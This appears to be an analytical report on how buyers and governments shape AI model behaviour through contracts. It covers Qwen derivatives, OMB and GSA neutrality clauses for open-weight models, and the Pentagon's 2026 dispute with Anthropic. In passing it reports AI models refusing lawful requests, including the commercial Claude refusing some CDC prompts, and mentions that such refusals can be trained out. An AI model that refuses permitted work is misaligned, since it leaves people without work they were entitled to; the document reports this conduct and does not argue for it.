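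A business that wanted Composer 2 to meet a requirement would have had to negotiate it with Cursor, the company it was paying. Moonshot and Fireworks dealt with Cursor and had made no promise to its customers. Cursor could have agreed to more training, a different system prompt or extra filters, but it could not have documented Moonshot's training data, which Moonshot had never given it. A customer whose rules excluded Chinese models would not have learned from the launch announcement that using Composer 2 would break them.

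The answer can also change between versions. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Cursor later began training new models from scratch and arranged to use hardware from SpaceX, in a deal that also gave SpaceX the right to buy Cursor. A customer that approved Composer 2 because of its base, or despite it, would need to ask again about its successors.

### Many variants from a few bases

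A single requirement is easy to avoid because so many derivatives are available. A user who dislikes a model's refusals needs only one version without them, however few people have downloaded it. Even if an agency persuaded Alibaba to make the next Qwen refuse more, that user could keep an older copy or wait for someone to alter the new one.

Buyers still have less choice than the number of variants suggests. The AI Wire reported that 28,531, or 19%, of the 151,448 Qwen derivatives counted in August were conversions to a single file format used for running models on ordinary computers. Qwen itself had published only 54 of those conversions. Including conversions to other formats would raise the share. Compressing a model can change its behavior, as when censorship returned in Perplexity's version of R1, but people usually do it to save memory. Many of the remaining derivatives adapt Qwen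 to a task or a language. The platform's records don't show how many of them change what Qwen refuses to do or how it answers political questions, whether on purpose or by accident.

Downloads suggest that few of the variants reach many people. By August, 85.6% of the models on Hugging Face had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and 1.5% of models accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. In the data from Longpre and colleagues, more than 22% of downloads of recent models went to accounts that mainly repackage other developers' models in convenient formats. Someone who downloads a repackaged Qwen mostly gets the behavior Alibaba gave it.

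This supports the idea that a base developer shapes more models than any single buyer does, at least among open-weight ones. But a base developer like Alibaba can't change the copies people already have, and a company that builds on its model can train out a behavior it cares about, as Cursor did. The base developer's choices are most likely to survive where nobody further down the chain thought to test for them. A coding company probably wouldn't test how its model handles politics, though a government agency probably would.

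Buyers have little leverage over these defaults because they download the models for free and have no payment to withhold from Alibaba. An agency could publish a neutral version of Qwen, but judging by other models on the platform, it would probably get fewer than 200 downloads. If Alibaba made the same change in its next release, the change could spread through the roughly 200 Qwen derivatives that people upload every day.

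## Federal contract rules when the model has no seller

US federal rules on AI behavior rely heavily on withholding payment, so their drafters had to decide how to treat models that nobody sells. OMB exempted models that an agency acquires under a free, open-source license. GSA put the duties on the contractor that supplies the model, and by October 2026 it no longer required contractors to pass those duties on to developers who never handle government data.

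### From an executive order to a contract term

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", on July 23, 2025. Its truth-seeking principle requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Its ideological neutrality principle requires models to be nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate answers in favor of "ideological dogmas". It also bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

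The second part of the neutrality principle depends on intent. If an agency's assistant drifts left because a contractor tuned it on ordinary personnel guidance, as happened in one re-tuning experiment, nobody has intentionally encoded a partisan judgment. The exception for judgments that users can see is also broad enough that a developer could arguably keep a partisan instruction in the system prompt by letting users read it.

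OMB turned the principles into contract terms on December 11, 2025, in Memorandum M-26-04. Agencies must include these terms in every new solicitation or order for a language model. Where practicable, they should also add them to existing contracts, at the latest before extending those contracts. By March 11, 2026, each agency also had to give its staff a way to report answers that violate the principles. National security systems are exempt, although OMB encourages agencies to apply the memo to those systems where they can. The memo expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

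To enforce the terms, an agency should label them as material to the vendor's eligibility and payment. When staff report a slanted answer, the agency can ask the vendor to correct it and, if the vendor refuses, terminate the contract for default. Both correction and termination require a vendor. OMB acknowledges a weaker version of this problem with resellers, whose ability to change a model depends on the developer's cooperation. A reseller of a closed model can only ask the developer for a fix. A host running an open-weight model can re-tune it without the developer's help, but may have no one who can explain how it was trained.

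### What the open-source exemption covers

Under the memo's sixth footnote, agencies don't have to apply the memo to models "acquired pursuant to a free, open-source license", but they should set up procedures to check such models against the two principles before using them. OMB does not define the quoted phrase or give examples, so whether the exemption applies depends on how the agency gets the model.

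A free download of gpt-oss is the clearest case, because OpenAI released it under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source license. The agency only has to do the check. OMB doesn't specify any tests or a passing score, and it doesn't tell agencies whether to repeat the check after re-tuning the model. One agency could spend a month running paired political prompts in three languages while another only read the model card, and both could say they had followed the footnote.

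Whether the exemption covers Llama is less clear. Meta charges nothing for the model, but its license prohibits a list of uses, which puts it in the G7's "weights available" tier. Open-source licenses, as usually defined, don't prohibit particular uses, so on a strict reading Llama falls outside the exemption. This makes little practical difference to an agency that downloads the model itself, because it has no order to which it could add a neutrality term. The agency could still collect the documents that OMB has agencies request from vendors, most of which Meta publishes.

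A paid host is probably not exempt, even if it runs the same weights. The agency is buying a service under a contract, although the host acquired the model under the open-source license. OMB also applies the memo to any model an agency procures, however the agency deploys or modifies it, and discusses third-party providers at length without excusing those that use open models. The reason for the exemption doesn't apply either, because the agency has a vendor that can make a promise and lose payment for breaking it. A lawyer could still argue that the license governs the weights.

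The same reasoning applies when a contractor tunes an open-weight model and installs it on the agency's own machines, because the agency is still paying for an assistant even though the weights are free. OMB requires agencies to ask about models inside other products they buy, so a contractor can't avoid the memo's requirements by describing the sale as software or engineering work.

If the agency's own engineers tune the model, the agency may count as its developer. OMB tells agencies to consider applying the memo to models they develop, and expects them to document pre-training, evaluations, built-in controls and the use of feedback. An agency that re-tuned Llama could describe its own work in detail, but would have to rely on whatever Meta has published about the pre-training.

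| How the agency gets the model | Who gets paid | Do the memo's contract terms apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads gpt-oss (Apache 2.0) | Nobody | No, but the agency should check the model first |
| Downloads Llama (license bars some uses) | Nobody | Unclear, and there is no contract to put them in |
| Buys access to gpt-oss from a host | The host | Probably yes |
| Hires a contractor to tune and install gpt-oss | The contractor | Probably yes |
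| Re-tunes a download with its own staff | Nobody | No, but the agency may have to document its work as a developer |

The exemption replaces a vendor's promise with the agency's own check. That suits an agency with engineers and good tests, but it is risky for a small office that downloads a model because it involves less paperwork. The footnote requires the least from buyers who have no vendor to help them.

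### Three versions of the GSA clause

Many agencies buy through contracts that GSA has negotiated, so GSA's standard terms often determine what a neutrality requirement means in practice. GSA published a draft of its AI clause, 552.239-7001, on March 6, 2026, and a heavily revised draft on June 17. It released the final text at the end of September as a class deviation, which let contracting officers use the clause without waiting for formal rulemaking. The clause took effect on October 19.

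| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to ensure it | Must ensure it | "Reasonable efforts" at factual, objective answers |
| Government's right to use the model | Any lawful purpose | Purposes defined in the contract | The clause overrides conflicting vendor policies |
| Foreign models and components | Banned | Maximize use of US-controlled models, with incidental foreign components allowed | Origin terms remain, but need not flow down for some open software and models |
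| Government testing | At any time, with its own tests | Same | Same right, with "best efforts" by the contractor to provide the tools |
| Others in the supply chain | Contractor answers for anyone who provides, operates or licenses the model | Separate duties for four roles, including developer | Duties reach subcontractors that handle government data |

GSA tightened the neutrality term before weakening it. The March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma and required only "commercial efforts" to keep a system neutral. In June, GSA removed both the example and the "commercial efforts" qualifier, so contractors had to ensure neutrality. Pullin and colleagues warned that contractors could then no longer use a provider's ordinary commercial practices as an excuse.

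That standard would have been hard for anyone supplying an open-weight model to meet. The contractor would have been promising either that someone else's training was neutral or that its own re-tuning had fully corrected any slant. Re-tuning rarely removes a slant completely, so a contractor could do careful work and still break the June terms.

The final text requires the contractor to use reasonable efforts to "design, train, and configure" the model to give factual and objective answers, so careful work is probably enough to comply. A company that only runs gpt-oss did not design it, but it can still choose the model, tune it and write its system prompt. GSA also dropped the ban on embedding partisan judgments. According to *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), the contractor must still provide documentation and testing methods tied to the "unbiased AI principles" on request, and the government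 keeps the right to test for "unsolicited ideological content".

OMB's memo still requires agencies to put terms on both principles into their orders, but GSA's clause now covers most of the truth-seeking principle and very little of the neutrality one. An agency that buys an assistant through GSA will probably have to write its own neutrality term. Jessica Tillipman, who runs the procurement law program at George Washington University, told Will that GSA was limited in what it could do while the executive order stands.

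Law firms disagree about whether GSA had removed the March draft's ban on policy-based refusals by June. Pullin and colleagues reported that it had, but Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, listed the ban among the terms that had stayed largely the same. Both firms agree that GSA had narrowed the license for any lawful purpose. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the final clause takes precedence over conflicting contractor policies and terms of service, so the government's terms could still override a vendor's usage restriction.

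Even in March, GSA's ban on refusals, which followed the government's dispute with Anthropic, did not require a contractor to retrain the model or alter its weights. A contractor would have had to turn off filters and rewrite system prompts that blocked a lawful request, but could have left in place the refusals the model learned in training. The government could not have removed those refusals from a closed model, but if it ran gpt-oss on its own machines, it could have trained them out without OpenAI's approval.

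The government's right to test the system changed least. In all three versions, it may run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and ideological content on the system as its users receive it. The March draft let GSA keep its tests secret. By June, GSA had to reveal them if it acted against a contractor based on a finding of bias. The right is more valuable with a closed model, which the government can't otherwise examine. It is still useful with an open-weight model on a host's servers, because the host may have compressed the weights or added filters, and testing the public download would not reveal either change.

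Before a contractor retires a model, the clause also requires it to use reasonable efforts to let the government try the successor alongside the old model, for 30 days if the new version is a major one and 15 if it is minor. Zava (2026) points out in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* that there is an exception for models somebody else controls. If a third party decides to retire the model, the contractor only has to notify the government within five business days and make its best efforts to provide the successor when it becomes available. Zava's example is a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that Anthropic retired on November 30 with 61 days' notice. No integrator could have kept that version running, whereas a host could keep gpt-oss running for as long as the agency was willing to pay, because OpenAI can't withdraw the weights.

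GSA also limited what a contractor can lose if the government terminates an order for cause. The contractor may then owe the cost of shutting the system down. The March draft set no ceiling on that cost, and the June draft left the percentage blank. Will reports that the final clause caps it at 25% of the order's value. In the bargaining example, where the agency paid 25.5, the contractor could owe at most about 6.4. If it saw a one-in-ten chance of termination, the risk would add at most 0.64 to its cost of 10 for meeting the requirement. But the government can now suspend use of a model at any time, while the June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor fixed a performance problem.

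The rules on fine-tuned weights also affect spillover. Under the March draft, the government owned any model that a contractor fine-tuned for it, and the contractor could not use that model for anyone else without written permission. According to Zava, the final clause requires the contractor to delete fine-tuned weights when the contract ends, unless the government directs otherwise. So if a contractor made an unusually even-handed version of gpt-oss for an agency, schools and banks would not get it unless the government chose to release it. The rule protects any government data in the weights, but it also blocks the most direct way for a federal neutrality requirement to improve the open models that other people use.

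### Who answers for an open-weight model

A flowdown is a term that a prime contractor must pass on to its subcontractors. Suppose a contractor builds an agency's assistant on gpt-oss and pays a host to run it. The contractor has agreements with the agency and the host, but none with OpenAI beyond the public license, and OpenAI may not know the project exists.

GSA's March draft would have made the contractor responsible for every "service provider", which included any entity that directly or indirectly licenses an AI system. That definition is broad enough to include OpenAI. The June draft replaced it with four roles (developer, operator, integrator and service provider), each with its own duties. The contractor would have had to get each company to accept the relevant duties or attest that it had met them. Even if the contractor asked only for an attestation, someone at OpenAI would have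 had to sign it for a customer that had paid OpenAI nothing.

GSA received more than 75 comments by early August, and one of the main complaints was about the flowdown duties for open-weight developers. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports Nvidia's argument that open publishers who never receive or process government data could not fulfill these duties, so the rule would shut their models out of federal contracts. Nvidia executive Bruce Andrews wrote, "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." PSC (2026), a trade group for government contractors, also called the flowdown duties for open-weight developers unworkable. ACT (2026), which represents small software companies, asked GSA to exclude open-weight developers that don't host a service.

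Palantir, whose platform gives customers access to other companies' models, made the opposite objection. It said that holding a platform to the rule's standards for models it does not control was "fundamentally flawed and irrational," and urged GSA to withdraw the whole proposal. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of federal contractors, said its members generally could not guarantee a model's neutrality. BSA, which represents business software companies, wanted the clause limited to developers, with an exception for service providers that build custom systems for the government.

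Each of these objections is reasonable, but they are hard to satisfy together. If the publisher owes nothing because it never sees the data, and the platform owes nothing because it did not train the model, the government cannot hold anyone to a requirement about an open-weight model's answers. The companies also had something to gain, since Nvidia sells the chips that run open models and Palantir would rather resell models without guaranteeing them.

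Nvidia had the stronger argument. A developer that has published its weights can't change the copy a host is running, so it couldn't fulfill a duty to keep that copy neutral. Palantir's argument is better for closed models than for open ones. A platform that offers GPT-6 can't retrain it, but a platform that runs gpt-oss can tune it, filter it, test it or offer a different model. The platform can't redo the base training, which is a good reason to ask it for reasonable efforts instead of a guarantee.

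GSA's final text is close to this. It removed the four roles and defined a subcontractor as a company that supplies something in connection with the contract and also processes, transmits or handles government data. Requirements flow down to those subcontractors if they design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor the model. In the example, this covers the host, because every question from the public passes through its servers, but not OpenAI, which supplies nothing under the contract and receives no data. The contractor remains responsible for carrying out the clause. It must make its best efforts to vet its subcontractors, and must tell the contracting officer about a material violation within 72 hours.

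The data test may also exempt some developers of closed models. If a cloud company runs a closed model for the government and keeps the prompts away from the developer, the developer arguably handles no government data. The agency would then depend on the cloud company's promise about a model the company can't retrain. This would leave the agency worse off than relying on a host for gpt-oss, and open weights would not be the cause.

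The clause also doesn't apply to tools that contractors use only internally, unless the contracting officer says otherwise. A consultant could use an unmodified Qwen model on their own laptop to draft a report for the agency, and they would have no duty under the clause regarding the model's slant, even though the agency would read the report.

### Origin rules and the new definitions

GSA added three definitions to the final clause. An Open-Weight Model makes only its weights public, while a Fully Open Model also makes its code and data public. An Open-LLM Component is free and open-source software that forms part of a system and is available as source code, under a license that lets anyone use, study, modify and redistribute it. The program that loads the weights and runs the model would be an example.

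The definitions matter mainly for the rules on foreign origin and control. Prime contractors don't have to pass these rules down when they concern a Fully Open Model or an Open-LLM Component. Will reports that this exemption doesn't cover models that are only open-weight. So the host in the example would receive the origin and control rules along with all the others if it ran gpt-oss, but only the others if it ran AI2's fully open OLMo.

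A contractor might argue that weights released under Apache 2.0 are an Open-LLM Component because anyone may use, modify and redistribute them. That argument would probably fail, because weights are the product of training and not source code in any ordinary sense. GSA would also have had little reason to define open-weight models separately if weights qualified as components.

The relief therefore covers almost no model that a buyer would choose for its quality, since fully open models are not yet competitive. Every leading open model, American or Chinese, falls in the category without relief. For gpt-oss this mostly means paperwork, because an American company developed it and a US host can easily accept terms that require US control. Compliance is harder with Qwen and DeepSeek. The June draft barred entities under the direction, influence or control of an adversary government from developing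 or operating the core model. BSA had asked GSA to drop the foreign restrictions on open-source components, and the final text meets that request only in part.

One argument for treating the two kinds of model differently is that a buyer with the training data can look for the cause of a slant, or for documents that someone planted to change the model's behavior. But very few contractors could search trillions of tokens, and a host that runs Qwen on its own servers in Virginia sends nothing to Alibaba. The origin rules address both foreign access to government data and foreign influence over answers. Running the weights locally deals with the first concern, but a contractor can only reduce the second by testing and re-tuning the model.

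The European Union also gives less relief to models than to other open software. Article 25 of its AI Act provides for a written agreement between the maker of a high-risk AI system and the companies that supply its parts, to give the maker the information and technical access it needs. The article exempts people who publish tools and components under a free and open-source license, but not those who publish general-purpose models, even if they publish everything. The EU's model contract clauses for public buyers, updated in March 2025, are voluntary and follow the Act's duties on risk management, documentation and human oversight. They contain no counterpart to the American rule on ideology. They too are promises by a supplier, and a European town that downloads a model itself has no supplier to sign them.

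### How far open weights explain the softer clause

GSA told contractors it did not expect to publish a line-by-line account of its changes. A spokesperson said the agency wanted to reduce duplicate compliance work, clarify definitions and make the clause more commercially workable. The best evidence of why GSA made each change is therefore its timing and how closely it matches what commenters asked for.

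Open weights are the best explanation for the flowdown change. Nvidia asked in August for duties that follow the data, and two months later GSA adopted almost the same test. Trade groups had made the same point about open-weight developers. Some commenters objected more broadly to duties on companies outside the prime contract, so GSA might have narrowed the flowdown anyway, but open models were a case where compliance was impossible, not just expensive.

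Industry criticism explains part of the change on foreign components. The March ban covered open-source code and research from abroad, which was among the main reasons for the criticism, according to Pullin and colleagues. Nearly all AI systems, including closed ones, contain some foreign open-source code, so the ban would have affected American developers too. By October GSA had given further relief to open code and fully open models, but not to open-weight models. It would have included them if its main aim had been to make room for them.

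Open weights have little to do with the license for any lawful purpose. In April, NetChoice (2026), a trade association for online businesses, asked for narrower license grants to protect developers' proprietary work. GSA had narrowed the license by June, before the August comments about open-weight models. The dispute was about closed models, because a developer that has published its weights under Apache 2.0 has already granted broader rights than GSA ever requested.

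The objections to the neutrality requirement are mostly unrelated to open weights and would remain if every model were closed. Contractors said they could not guarantee the neutrality of models that other people had trained, which is also true of resellers of closed models. EFF, the Center for Democracy & Technology and two other civil-liberties groups named the "unbiased AI principles" as a key concern in a joint letter. Corynne McSherry of EFF told Will that she didn't know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" meant, and worried that officials could use the phrase to exclude views they disliked. Tillipman called the requirement unworkable "both technically and contractually".

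Bargaining theory supports the same conclusion. When the price is fixed, a good open model can help a buyer insist on a clause. If GSA had been bargaining on that basis, better open models should have made the clause stricter between March and October. Instead, it became less strict while the gap between open and closed models stayed small. One explanation is that sellers also had an alternative. Companies warned in August that they might sell to the government through contracts other than GSA's, which would have left GSA with a strict clause and fewer vendors.

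The fallback may also have been less useful to GSA than it would be to an individual agency. GSA negotiates for the whole government, including many offices that could not run a model themselves, so it can't credibly threaten to move all of them to Llama. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final wording still left room for an official to "attempt to force the hand of a vendor". Such an official would have more leverage in an agency that already runs a tuned open model, because the agency could switch to that model.

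## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and the models that replaced Claude

In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for every lawful purpose. By September, the Pentagon had moved most of its classified AI work to other models, and the replacements that officials named were all closed. Open-weight models seem to have done little to help the Pentagon switch. The government also threatened Anthropic's business with other customers, which ordinary buyers don't have the power to do, but Anthropic kept its restrictions.

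### What each side wanted

US defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for military customers was looser than its commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without a human decision. Neither side disputes this history, which appears in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

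In fall 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing Claude for GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general-purpose AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped all but those two. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to other vendors. He ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days (Tillipman, 2026, *Military AI Policy by Contract*).

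Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that lawmakers did not have in mind when they wrote the existing rules. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor.

Hegseth believed that the president and the public should decide, within the law, how the military operates, and that a technology company should have no veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had offered exceptions to its limits only if the Pentagon called for permission in real time, which he described as giving the company an approval role in military operations. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought such a role beyond its usage restrictions.

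Anthropic had less control than this argument suggests. It could not see the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a copy of Claude once the Pentagon or a contractor had installed it. Its two restrictions were contract terms that it had no technical means to enforce. The Pentagon therefore already had one of the main advantages of open weights, a copy that the developer can't access. A model under the Apache 2.0 license would also have permitted any use, and the Pentagon's engineers could have trained out its refusals. With Claude, the Pentagon needed Anthropic's agreement to use the model without restrictions and Anthropic's help to remove refusals.

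### The ultimatum and the lawsuits

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that Congress created to keep sabotaged technology out of national security systems. Hegseth said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

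The next day, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on March 3. The following morning, Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

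Hegseth relied on two laws that different courts review, so Anthropic sued twice. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions on March 26 and ruled mostly for Anthropic on August 27. She found that officials had punished the company for publicly criticizing the government, and that its conduct did not fit the legal definition of a supply-chain risk. By then, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose any vendor it liked, but objected to the measures that went beyond that choice, such as the ban on contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic.

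The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the other case. In April, it refused to suspend the second designation during an active military conflict. It saw only a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" on Anthropic's side, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25, it upheld the designation two to one. The majority thought it reasonable to exclude a company that had refused these uses, and took seriously the danger that an overly constrained model might shut down and cause an operation to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

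The two courts were partly concerned with different risks. Lin found that Anthropic could not switch off an installed model. The D.C. Circuit's majority cited both the contract dispute and restrictions built into Claude, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). A model can refuse a request because of its training, without any action by Anthropic. In 2025, for example, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. But deleting two clauses from a contract would not change a model's training, and the models that replaced Claude can refuse requests too.

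Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to ABC News, she argued that a contractor that is "honest and upfront" about enforcing its restrictions is not the kind of risk the law lets the government blacklist. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly argues that the majority relied on a dictionary for key terms when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a risk. If the ruling stands, developers may give the Pentagon grounds to exclude them by openly stating their usage restrictions.

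The ruling may not stand. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take it, because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Lin's ruling was still in effect in late September. The result resembles what MeriTalk described in April, when Anthropic could not get Pentagon contracts but could work with other agencies. Defense contractors could use Claude for anything except their Pentagon work.

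### The models that took over Claude's work

On September 10, Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the move away from Anthropic on classified systems was complete and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also reports Michael's claim that Maven, a Palantir system, had switched months earlier. Maven was probably the most important case, because the military was reportedly using Claude in it to propose targets in Iran.

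Michael said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both. He had led the failed negotiations and written the memo that justified the designation, so he had reason to describe the change as a success. He also didn't explain what the 90% measured. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. That official mostly blamed missing features, such as the ability to build agents on GenAI.mil, so the comparison is weak evidence about which model is better.

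*Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that GenAI.mil, which already offered Google's Gemini, added ChatGPT and Grok on August 31. The expansion gave 3 million military and civilian workers access to both, according to *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

| Model | Weights | Named Pentagon systems using it by September 2026 |
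|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ChatGPT | Closed | Maven (according to Michael), GenAI.mil |
| xAI's Grok | Closed | Maven (according to Michael), GenAI.mil |
| Google's Gemini | Closed | GenAI.mil |
| Nvidia's Nemotron | Open | None publicly confirmed |
| Reflection's models | Open | None publicly confirmed |

Nvidia and Reflection, which both develop open-weight models, were among eight companies that reached agreements with the Pentagon on May 1. The agreements let the Pentagon use the companies' models but don't show that it does. On June 30, Palantir announced a product that lets US agencies run and control Nvidia's Nemotron models in their own secure environments (Edwards, 2026, *Palantir Unveils NVIDIA Nemotron-Powered Engine for Agencies*). Palantir also supplies Maven, so an open model could plausibly enter military systems this way, but the announcement only offered the product to customers.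 When Michael described the migration in September, he didn't name any open-weight model.

ChatGPT took 203 days to launch on GenAI.mil after OpenAI announced its plans on February 9 in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026). In June, Kelley and Konkel (2026) reported a planned launch date in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’*, but the launch slipped by almost two months. If a model covered by a May 1 agreement also took 203 days, it would have gone live around November 20, so open models could have a larger role now than they did in September.

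### Where the Pentagon's leverage came from

Open weights probably did not give the Pentagon its leverage. If they had, Hegseth would probably have threatened to run a downloaded model, and open models would have taken over some of Claude's work. At the February meeting, he said instead that the Pentagon had "many other vendors to choose from" that had never raised Anthropic's concerns. The agreements with Nvidia and Reflection did not come until two months after the breakdown. In early 2026, few open models worked well as agents, and most of the strongest were Chinese, which would have made them hard for the Pentagon to accept.

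Bargaining theory also suggests that open models mattered little, because an open model doesn't strengthen a buyer's position if a closed rival is better and accepts the buyer's terms. Open models would have mattered more if OpenAI, Google and xAI had all insisted on Anthropic's two restrictions. The Pentagon might then have settled for Nemotron, a weaker model. That possibility could have discouraged closed developers from holding out together, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, seemed more concerned about a closed rival. He told employees he expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted.

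The availability of closed rivals explains the Pentagon's departure much better than the availability of open-weight models does. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal hours after Hegseth announced the designation. OpenAI and the Pentagon had been negotiating for a few days, so the Pentagon had a replacement nearly arranged when its deadline for Anthropic passed.

But the Pentagon could not switch quickly. On March 5, its technology office ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, but removal from classified systems was still unfinished on September 10, nine days after the deadline. Tillipman cites a report that commanders had become so dependent on Claude that the government would have used its legal powers to keep the model until it had a substitute. Michael's friendly email of March 4 suggests that he still preferred a deal with Anthropic to going without Claude. He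 later said the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model.

The model the Pentagon got from OpenAI is also subject to some developer control. The published terms allow any lawful use and refer to existing laws and Pentagon policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons. After a public backlash, OpenAI added that the Pentagon would not intentionally use its system for domestic surveillance of Americans. Tillipman argues that the government would interpret these limits itself. OpenAI also says it runs the model only in the cloud, monitors its use and can update the filters around it. If OpenAI keeps those controls, it can block a request in a way that Anthropic could not. The Pentagon therefore got the contract wording it wanted but may have less technical control over OpenAI's model than it had over Claude.

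The government's legal power affected what Anthropic would lose by refusing. In the bargaining example, a developer that loses a sale gets nothing. If refusing also costs it 25 in business with other customers, it would accept a clause that costs it 30 for any price above 5, because its net loss would be less than 25. An open model can't create this pressure, because it improves the buyer's alternative without worsening the developer's.

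Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". That is at least 20 times the average annual value of its agreement with the Pentagon, which was at most $100 million. Anthropic made the estimate in a lawsuit and had reason to put it high. The agreement also understates what Anthropic earned from defense work, because it sold Claude to the military through partners as well. Still, more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the government's actions, and one partner replaced Claude with a rival model on a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

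Even so, Anthropic didn't give in. It may have expected the courts to help, and they soon did in part. It may also have valued the restrictions more than the revenue, since it told the Pentagon that dropping them would "erode the very purpose" of the company. Lin concluded from the government's later filings that accepting the terms on February 27 would not have spared Anthropic the penalty. If Anthropic had known this, the threat would have given it no reason to agree. But Hegseth had presented the penalty as avoidable, so the threat probably did put pressure on Anthropic at the time.

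Lin thought the government also wanted to make an example of Anthropic, which would have put pressure on other developers. That may have worked on some of them, although OpenAI was already negotiating before the designation. The Pentagon could leave because Anthropic had rivals with closed models, and the government's legal power made refusing damaging to Anthropic.

Anthropic kept some bargaining power because it had a new model that the government wanted. In April, it announced Mythos, which it was making available for defensive cybersecurity work. Its executives were soon discussing collaboration with the White House. According to news reports cited by the federal court for the Northern District of California, the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying the model. Agencies could replace Claude for ordinary work more easily than they could replace Mythos.

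### Open models as a limit on governments

The dispute also supports an argument that open models protect people from governments. Officials can threaten a company that has a few large customers, cut off its contracts or try to force it to supply a product, but they can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. If a contractor had built its software on an open-weight model, an order against the model's developer would not have stopped the software from working. A government with a good open model of its own would also have less reason to force a private developer to cooperate.

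The best reply is that open weights protect a model's users but make its developer's restrictions harder to enforce. If Anthropic had published Claude's weights, the Pentagon could have used the model for surveillance or autonomous weapons without negotiating. A license could have prohibited those uses, but Anthropic would have had to detect a violation and go to court. Publishing the weights would therefore have removed one obstacle to mass surveillance, even if critics of surveillance trusted Anthropic more than the government.

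Governments also have other ways to apply pressure. Hegseth's order was directed at companies that did business with Anthropic, and he could have told defense contractors not to use a particular open model in their military work. Open weights protect existing copies well, but they do much less to keep new models coming from a company that the government wants to punish, because that company still has offices, staff and government customers.

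### Why a bank is in a different position

A bank that wants fewer restrictions can buy from someone else, but unlike the Pentagon, it can't label Anthropic a security risk, order other companies to stop dealing with it or threaten to seize its product. The case therefore can't show how a developer responds when it would lose only one sale by refusing. Anthropic refused under much greater pressure, which suggests an ordinary customer would not have persuaded Anthropic to drop those two restrictions. Anthropic may well give way on restrictions that matter less to it, as it did with most of the ones the Pentagon disliked.

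Open weights may also help commercial buyers more than this case suggests. The Pentagon took 18 months to vet Anthropic for classified work, and any replacement also had to pass security checks. A bank has fewer such barriers and may be willing to use a Chinese model, so it could try an open alternative in days. It is also less likely to need permission that developers rarely give. For example, it can probably find both open and closed models that answer questions about loans without needless refusals.

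## Falling prices and whether one buyer's requirement becomes the market default

A bank that never asks for political neutrality could still get a more neutral model if a developer changes its general-release version to meet the federal government's terms. But developers can usually make a separate version cheaply, and tests since Executive Order 14319 show little change in most general-release models. Falling prices leave developers less money for compliance, but they also make a large contract harder to give up.

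### How one market's rules reach other markets

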